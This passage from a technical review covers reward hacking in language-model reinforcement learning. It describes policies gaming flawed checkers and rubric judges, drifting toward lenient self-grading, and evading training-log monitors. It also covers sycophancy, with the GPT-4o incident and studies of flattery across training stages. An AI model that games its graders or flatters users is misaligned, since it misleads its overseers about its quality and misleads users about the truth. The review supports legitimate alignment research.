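| Hybrid | 64.3 | 85.0 | 54.0 |

Training lasted only one pass over the data, which was too short to show whether the policy would learn to exploit the small margin between right and wrong answers. All the training prompts had stored answers, so the conversation scores reflect how training on these prompts carried over to conversation.

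### Partial checks on open-ended prompts

Without a checker, HERO has only one band, G3PO sorts by the reward model's score alone, and VeriGate has no checker results to base its switching on, so all three become ordinary training against a reward model. Pronesti and colleagues tested their medical models on 2,242 open-ended questions, with Claude Opus 5 grading the answers against rubrics. The model trained with G3PO scored 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for the checker alone and 19.1% for the process reward model alone. The models had trained on multiple-choice questions, so these scores are evidence that skills learned with a checker transfer to open-ended answers, but they don't show how to reward such answers in training.

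A program can still check parts of many open-ended replies. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, language models write the code checks and the rubric for each prompt before training starts. Requirements that depend on meaning never become code. During training the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where s_r is the weighted share of the rubric met, s_c is the share of code checks passed and s_g is a language model's overall rating, each between 0 and 1. If the prompt contains no explicit limits, the s_c term drops out, and language models supply the whole reward.

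Because the scores are added, high scores on other measures can outweigh a failed check. Suppose the baker wants a plan of at most 200 words that mentions permits, and α is 1. A polished plan of 300 words that scores 0.9 on the rubric, 0.5 on the checks and 0.9 overall gets 0.77. A plainer plan that meets both requirements and scores 0.6 on the other two measures gets 0.73. The researchers lower α during training, so the overall rating counts for less as the policy has more time to learn to exploit it. They also don't divide by each group's standard deviation, so the update preserves these proportions.

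After about 800 steps, Qwen3-4B had improved from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench, where programs check whether responses follow the instructions, and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing test. The IFBench gain is more reliable evidence that the reward worked, because it doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

Giving such checks strict priority would often be a mistake. If the length limit set HERO's bands, a useless plan of 190 words would outrank an excellent one of 205. Strict priority makes sense when no amount of quality could excuse failing the check. An invented quotation is a good candidate because a program can search the cited document for the quoted words, though it can't tell whether the passage supports the claim. Partial credit makes more sense for lesser requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) turns each prompt into a fixed list of yes-or-no criteria and rewards the share met, so a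 reply that meets two of three gets 2/3 instead of 0. However, a learned model judges those criteria, so the policy may learn to fool it.

Once every reply in a group passes such checks, the learned scores alone decide the update. A reply can praise the bakery plan warmly and still stay within 200 words. A language model could grade replies against a rule prohibiting unsupported praise, as with OpenAI's rule against judgmental refusals. This would address the problem directly, but the grader would also need protection from exploitation by the policy trained to satisfy it.

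## Experiments on reward hacking and the measures against it

Researchers measure how far a policy exploits its grader by training the policy against one scorer, the proxy, and grading its responses with a better one, the gold scorer, which is not used in training. If the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the reward.

### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. Human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold scorer. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO.

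The gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain has gone once d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 7.4 nats and is back at its starting level by 55. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. By this formula, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore lose everything it had gained.

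Making the proxy larger mainly reduced b, which made the peak higher and later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy the gold score was about the same with or without it. In this experiment the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

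The rise and fall in gold score has held up with newer models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score. They optimised by picking the best of several samples or reweighting the policy's responses, so their test doesn't cover reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a reward model.

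### Newer judges and rubrics

The reward model that scores best on a test set may not train the best policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using as reward models judges that either gave only a verdict or reasoned first. The gold scorer was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold scorer more often on a fixed set of stories, but they trained the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at an earlier checkpoint, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later one, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

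The policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for the others. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

The ranking of the two kinds of judge is uncertain, because the gold scorer also gave bare verdicts and came from the same model family. When a different judge compared the best outputs, the policies trained on bare verdicts won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those runs, 94% of the best-rated stories opened with the same line. The benefit of a larger judge looks better supported, since a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on bare verdicts kept improving as the judge grew to 14 billion parameters.

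Rubrics don't prevent the decline either. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, the policy was graded on a separate benchmark by both Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold score) and the training judge (the proxy score). The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

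Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking on individual criteria. At each checkpoint, they calculated what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

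Using a stronger judge did not eliminate reward hacking. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge, models grading by the rubric preferred it to the policy from before training, but models grading without the rubric preferred the earlier policy. Factual correctness and conciseness had declined. The rubrics mostly rewarded a response for including things, so the policy could improve its score by writing longer answers with more claims, and a stronger model applying the same rubric would not detect this.

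### Flawed checkers and policies that judge themselves

An incomplete checker can produce the same pattern. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin trained a 500-million-parameter model to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer using a table in the prompt. The checker tested only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so copying the hint always earned the reward. During 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

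This setting is highly artificial. The researchers planted the hint, and before reinforcement learning they trained the model on examples, 30% of which copied it. The experiment therefore shows how fast training can amplify a hack that the policy already uses, but gives little evidence about how often policies discover one. In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the initial share of hacks among accepted responses. At 10%, correctness kept improving. At 30%, it improved and then fell, and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

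Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic runs that also suggest a policy must be able to find a checker's error by chance before it can exploit it. When a checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker wrongly accepted such responses only half the time, the policy did not learn to use the word.

A policy that judges its own responses can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. *Soft-SVeRL* tested this on instructions that a program can check, but did not use the program in training. The policy graded each of its responses against a checklist, and the same update trained it both to write and to judge. It drifted towards answering "yes" to every item, and its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. When a frozen copy of the starting policy did the judging, the score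 was 73.8% after 200 steps, so training had almost no effect on it. This suggests that the shared update caused the collapse, though the two runs differed in length.

Three additions stabilised training: labelled examples for the judge, a penalty on "yes" verdicts for responses that had failed overall, and training on the policy's current outputs. With all three and eight votes per item, the policy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, it reached 84.2% after 500 steps.

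### KL penalties, reference resets and gradient regularisation

The size of a KL penalty matters, as well as its presence. Raychev and colleagues used online direct preference optimisation, which samples two replies, asks the judge for the better one and raises its probability relative to the other. Its coefficient β plays the same role as in a KL penalty. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the policy's peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. At β = 0.1, the policy had hardly moved from its starting point. The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so the gold rating at β = 0.002 might have declined with longer training.

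Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty for each model, so their results show what a well-chosen value can do. They trained policies on general instructions against a reward model, then measured how often a language model preferred the policy's reply to a reference reply:

| Measure | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
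| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resetting the reference model made little difference here and lowered the score of the largest policy. It had helped a lot in the summarisation experiment, but only with three of the four models. Resetting also takes many more training steps, because each period between resets has to continue well after the reward has levelled off.

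Gradient regularisation, the method that did best, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

A large gradient means a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply, so the penalty steers the policy towards flat regions, as resets also do. The trainer estimates the extra term by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights. In the math runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

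The method also helped in separate runs on grade-school math. With a language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 67.8% accuracy, about 12 points more than with a KL penalty. With a rule-based checker, it reached 75.7%, about 3 points more than without any penalty. The models are small, and the same language model supplied the preferences and judged the replies in the table above.

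### Changing the reward itself

Developers can also clip or reshape the scores before computing advantages. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compares the reply's score r with the scores of M reference replies to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

The function σ is steepest when the reply is about as good as the references and flattens above that level, so further increases in the score add less and less to the reward.

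Suppose the reply praising the bakery plan uses a trick that raises its score from 2.1 to 12, and a single reference reply scores 0.4. With raw scores and group normalisation, the reply that asks about rent now gets an advantage of −0.36, so the update discourages it. With shaped scores it gets +0.50, but the reply using the trick still gets the highest advantage, +1.36. Once every reply in the group uses the trick, the shaped scores are all close to 1, and group normalisation magnifies the tiny differences between them. Shaping should therefore work better in a trainer that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

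An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This helps where the models make different mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, noise and biases, including a bias toward long answers. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. Averaging their scores would then cut the variance of the error to about half that of a single judge, whereas nine independent judges would cut it to a ninth. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that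 ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Running several reward models on every response also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

Yang and colleagues get some of the same effect from one judge. Their method, rubric dropout, drops a random 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step, and drops the same ones for every response to that prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion is then not rewarded every time. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions the gain was 2 points. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, but it only slows the decline in gold score. The science run without dropout had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping that run near its peak would have helped more than dropout did. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead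 repairs faulty criteria before training starts, and a developer could combine the two methods.

Controlling length removes one easy way to earn reward, but not necessarily the others. For methods that learn directly from preference pairs, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse. NVIDIA's reported results for its length term concern verbosity, not reward hacking.

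### Retraining the reward model on current outputs

Scorers can become less reliable as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a strong model's. Collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs addresses this problem directly.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. In a small recent test, *Soft-SVeRL* raised the final IFEval score from 75.6% to 76.3% by adding the policy's current outputs to the judge's training examples. The labels for those outputs came from the judge's own repeated votes, so the gain may understate what independent labels would do. Independent labels are the main expense, and they have to come from people or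 models with different weaknesses, or the new reward model will relearn the old errors.

### Stopping early

If the gold score peaks and then falls, the simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint from the peak, but that checkpoint can be hard to find. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at or near the last checkpoint, so it didn't show when to stop. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

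Measuring when a policy peaks is better than training it for a fixed number of steps. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes with the same reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. DeepSeek's 400 steps might therefore be too many for another policy.

Yang and colleagues' gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which makes it too expensive to score every response but not to run a test every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In all four runs,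 the step with the smallest gap was within 100 steps of the one the panel rated best. The method requires a written rubric, so it doesn't apply to a reward model that returns only a number.

### Spending a limited budget on audits

An audit is a check by a scorer too resource-intensive to run on every response. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to combine a limited number of audits with checkers. In the main setting, a policy solving programming problems could define its own test function, which a weak checker then ran. The problem's real tests served as the audit. Training started from a checkpoint where 24% of responses were hacks.

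Their method starts with the groups in which the weak checker accepted the fewest responses. If it accepts k of K responses, each accepted one gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16 responses, a passing response has a normalized advantage of 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when twelve do. An undetected hack is therefore reinforced three times as strongly in the group with four passes, so auditing groups with few passes corrects more.

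The reward for a caught hack also affects training. A pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all four accepted responses are hacks and the trainer lowers their reward to 0.5, the whole group has equal scores and provides no training signal. Li and colleagues instead gave caught hacks −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the update makes the hacks less likely.

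When the budget allowed audits of a third of the accepted responses, hacking fell to near zero in all three repetitions. When groups were audited in random order with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of responses in the last ten steps were still hacks, close to the 53% without audits. In another comparison, which audited the eight groups with the fewest passes, the hacking rate was 46% when caught hacks received a reward of 0.5 and 0.04% when they received −2.5. Auditing 20% of accepted responses, rather than a third, was also enough to bring hacking near zero, but 10% was not.

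*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to estimate which direction of change in the weights would make hacks more common, and subtracts that direction from the update. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited (293 audits) and 95.2% when a random quarter were (72 audits). Random selection worked here partly because the method scales up each caught hack to stand for those the audits missed. Li and colleagues found that similar scaling also suppressed hacking, but on a second task the share of new problems the resulting policies solved was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with their own method.

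Both papers assume that the audit is reliable. For reward-model prompts, the auditor would be a person or a stronger judge, and there is no count of passes for deciding which replies to audit first. A developer could start with the replies that have the largest positive advantages, which follows the same reasoning but has not been tested.

### What researchers have tried in a mixed run

Almost all of this evidence comes from runs that used only one kind of reward. The table separates tests on reward models and judges from tests on checkers, and adds the closest available evidence from runs that used both.

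| Measure | Reward model or judge | Checker | Both rewards in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Helps if tuned, costly if too strong | Little or no gain in accuracy | Tülu 3 tests, with both scores on the same math answers |
| Reference resets | Large gains in summarisation, mixed elsewhere | No comparison | No comparison |
| Gradient regularisation | Helps | Helps | Untested |
| Reshaping scores | Proposed for reward models | Not needed for 0/1 rewards | HERO's bands, on math |
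| Ensembles | Reduce hacking but do not end it | Untested | Untested |
| Dropping rubric criteria | Slows the decline | Does not apply | Untested |
| Retraining the scorer | Helps, with shrinking gains | Does not apply | Untested |
| Length control | Shortens replies, may not reduce hacking | No comparison | Matched pairs in DeepSeek-R1, without a comparison |
| Stopping early | Effective if a gold scorer finds the peak | No comparison | 400 steps in DeepSeek-R1, without a comparison |
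| Audits | Untested | Large reduction in hacking | Untested |

The Tülu 3 and HERO tests score each response with both a checker and a reward model, so they don't show how well a measure against reward hacking works when the router picks one scorer for each prompt.

### Signs to watch during a run

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that training logs alone cannot guarantee that reward hacking is detected. Suppose the checker gives the same verdicts in two possible cases, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are hacks. The rewards, updates and KL divergence are then also the same, so a monitor that reads only these cannot distinguish the two cases. Internal signals can still be useful warnings, but the developer has to confirm them with outside judgments.

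On reward-model prompts, the clearest sign of reward hacking is a reward that rises while a held-out judge's score falls. Yang and colleagues point out that the size of the gap between the two scores means little, since one judge may be stricter, but that a constant bias cannot make the gap grow. At least one held-out judge should work without the training rubric, given the disagreement that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Length and repetition are also easy to track. In G3PO's long run, responses nearly doubled in length while accuracy slipped, and counting opening lines would have revealed the uniform stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

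A rising KL divergence on these prompts is harder to interpret, because the policy with the best gold rating in Raychev and colleagues' comparison had also moved the furthest from its starting point. A rise is still a reason to read a sample of replies, particularly if KL is rising much faster on these prompts than on the checkable ones. Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew when a policy began to exploit its judge.

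On checkable prompts, the equivalent of a held-out judge is a stricter check, such as a hidden test suite or a person reading accepted answers. Developers should also break accuracy down by difficulty. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a rule-based reward, accuracy on the easiest problems rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%.

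In a mixed run, the learned reward can also cause scores on checkable tasks to fall, as may have happened in DeepSeek's run. To test this, a developer could copy the policy and continue training the copy without the prompts that the reward model scores. If the copy's scores recover, the learned reward was probably responsible.

These comparisons need enough test prompts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It also reports that the ranking of models on a 36-question test changed when the test was expanded to 500 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and 2 with 500, so the smaller test could easily miss a decline as large as the one on HealthBench.

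## Sycophancy: the GPT-4o incident and what experiments add

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it. The company attributes the failure partly to a reward it had added, so the case shows what can happen when a developer changes the balance among rewards.

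### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data.

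Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not say how it computes that signal.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen without anyone lowering the weight on the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply about the bakery 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference in total reward by 0.15 in favour of the flattering reply. A developer who tested each change separately would find the candid reply still ahead by 0.25, but with all three changes the flattering reply leads by 0.05. If the trainer also normalises the total reward, adding a new reward that is independent of the primary one and varies as much cuts the primary reward's contribution to the advantages by 29%.

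The tests before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the new reward used, so training on that reward should also improve the trial's results.

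By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testers, and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

### How much one company's account can establish

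OpenAI is a good source for what it did, including the awkward fact that it overrode its testers' doubts. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, because the company calls it an "early assessment" and published no reward weights, no sycophancy scores from before and after the update, and no training run with one of the changes left out. Separating the effects of the three named changes would take up to eight runs, one for each combination of changes.

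The two accounts also differ on whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was new to training. The first describes it as an established part of training, while the second says the update introduced it as an additional reward. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, but neither account says whether it had.

The thumbs reward may not have been the only cause, since independent evidence suggests that memory could have contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta sent 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points across models. However, the profiles were synthetic, and OpenAI reports that memory made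 sycophancy worse in some cases but says it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers had described the likely mechanism before the incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons of replies. The researchers had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, though any single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

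The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, using persuasive replies that agreed with the user. The reward model scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately tough, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts as ranked by another reward model.

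Later measurements suggest that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human preferences. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
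|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreeing with people who are right. That is harmless in itself, but a reward model could learn from such pairs that agreement in general earns a higher score. The large figure for Chatbot Arena is more worrying because those voters were judging replies to their own messages.

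Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. A rater who holds the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt is likely to prefer a reply that confirms it. The three collections are consistent with this conjecture but differ in too many other ways to test it. Thumbs-up clicks are clearly feedback of this kind, since the person who wants to open the bakery also rates the advice.

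### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose four replies about the bakery are equally useful, but the reward model gives a bonus of 0.05 to the two that agree with the plan. The scores are 1.05, 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.025. After group normalisation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if a checker had marked two replies right and two wrong.

Real scores contain noise, which weakens the bonus's effect. If the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, agreeing replies in a large group have an average advantage only about 0.49 higher than the others, instead of 2. But random errors favour agreement on some prompts and candour on others, so they largely cancel over thousands of prompts, while the bonus favours agreement every time.

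Shapira and colleagues work out where this leads, using the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with the user's false claim, and p\* the probability under the optimal policy. Then their result is equivalent to

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

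where each m is an average over the reference model's replies of that kind. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m is larger for agreeing replies. If agreement simply adds 0.05 to the score and β is 0.1, the ratio is e^0.5, or 1.65. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 62% of the time, and one that agreed 1% of the time would do so 1.6% of the time. A model that rarely considers agreeing is therefore hard to make sycophantic.

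The average reward for agreement predicts whether training will raise or lower agreement only when optimisation is weak. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are smooth, and raters choose them over a correction 55% of the time. The tenth is crude, and raters choose it only 5% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the smooth replies score 0.20 above a correction and the crude one 2.94 below, so agreement scores 0.11 lower than a correction on average. With a very strong penalty (β = 10), training lowers agreement slightly, from 50% to 49.8%. With β at 0.1, agreement rises to 87%, because crude replies disappear and smooth ones become more common. A developer who checks only average scores could conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy and still train a sycophantic policy.

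Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

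This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more sycophantic feedback on users' work and repeated users' mistakes more often. When the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, repeated mistakes became less common. An overall average can hide a group of prompts on which sycophancy is growing.

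Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the amplification in actual training with GRPO. A language model graded replies from a 3-billion-parameter policy using rubrics for values such as supportiveness. One rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the instructions for writing it had not mentioned sycophancy. For each of 20 values, one run used a rubric that emphasised the value and another used one that emphasised its opposite.

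The average gap in inappropriate agreement between the paired runs grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. Every pair differed in the expected direction by the end, but the effect was modest, with 39.9% inappropriate agreement under the emphasised rubrics and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The researchers had chosen the emphasised values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Most groups differ in many things besides agreement, so a full-sized push in one group does not imply a large change in behaviour after 1,000 steps.

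### Measurements at successive stages of training

If reward models were the main source of sycophancy, it would be rare before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. The table shows two of these models, and higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
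|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

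Most of the sycophancy was already there after training on example answers. Preference training raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Both models learned from preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, so these figures don't measure a reward model's effect.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When they challenged the model after it had correctly answered a factual multiple-choice question, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The two studies used different questions and different forms of pressure, which evidently affects the results a lot.

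Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They distinguish following a claim that the user includes in the question from giving up an answer when the user objects. Pretrained models already followed users' claims. Giving up answers was largely absent from the pretrained models the researchers could test, but appeared in every later version. How this behavior changed during later training depended on the recipe. DPO reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

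*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest survey, supports the view that no single training stage is responsible for sycophancy. It covered 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In most lines, the models already yielded to users before post-training, and later training could raise or lower the rate. Removing preference training would therefore not remove sycophancy, although a bad reward can clearly make it worse.

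### Does the checkable part protect the learned part?

No published experiment appears to have trained the same starting model with checkers only, with a reward model only, and with both, then compared the sycophancy of the results. The nearest evidence comes from the final training stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which Yang and colleagues label RLVR. In five of the table's six rows, sycophancy was higher after this stage than before it. Most of the increases were tiny, but OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. Checkers may not have caused this rise, because the RLVR label does not guarantee that a checker scored every prompt. Still, the results provide no evidence that finishing with checkers cures sycophancy.

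Huang and Cai also studied versions of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model. They tested how well the pretrained model's behaviour predicted which questions the trained model would give in on under pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. For versions trained on math or code, adding the pretrained model's behaviour removed more than 90% of the remaining prediction error. For the standard released versions, which had also learned from examples and preferences, it removed less than 10%. After training on math or code, a model seems to give in on mostly the same questions as before, though this result doesn't show how often it gives in.

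This makes sense, because ordinary checkable prompts contain no mistaken user to agree with. Checkers could help indirectly by making a policy more confident in its answers, since Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts little amplification when the policy almost never agrees with a mistaken user. But confidence did not reliably protect the models that Yao and colleagues tested. When the user replied to OLMo 2's correct answers with a wrong alternative, every version trained beyond pretraining gave up all of the most confident fifth of its answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its most confident answers, so a training recipe can produce more resistance.

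### Changing the preference data

Removing sycophantic examples works poorly when no individual example looks sycophantic. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a much smaller one wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way under pressure. Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, and it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

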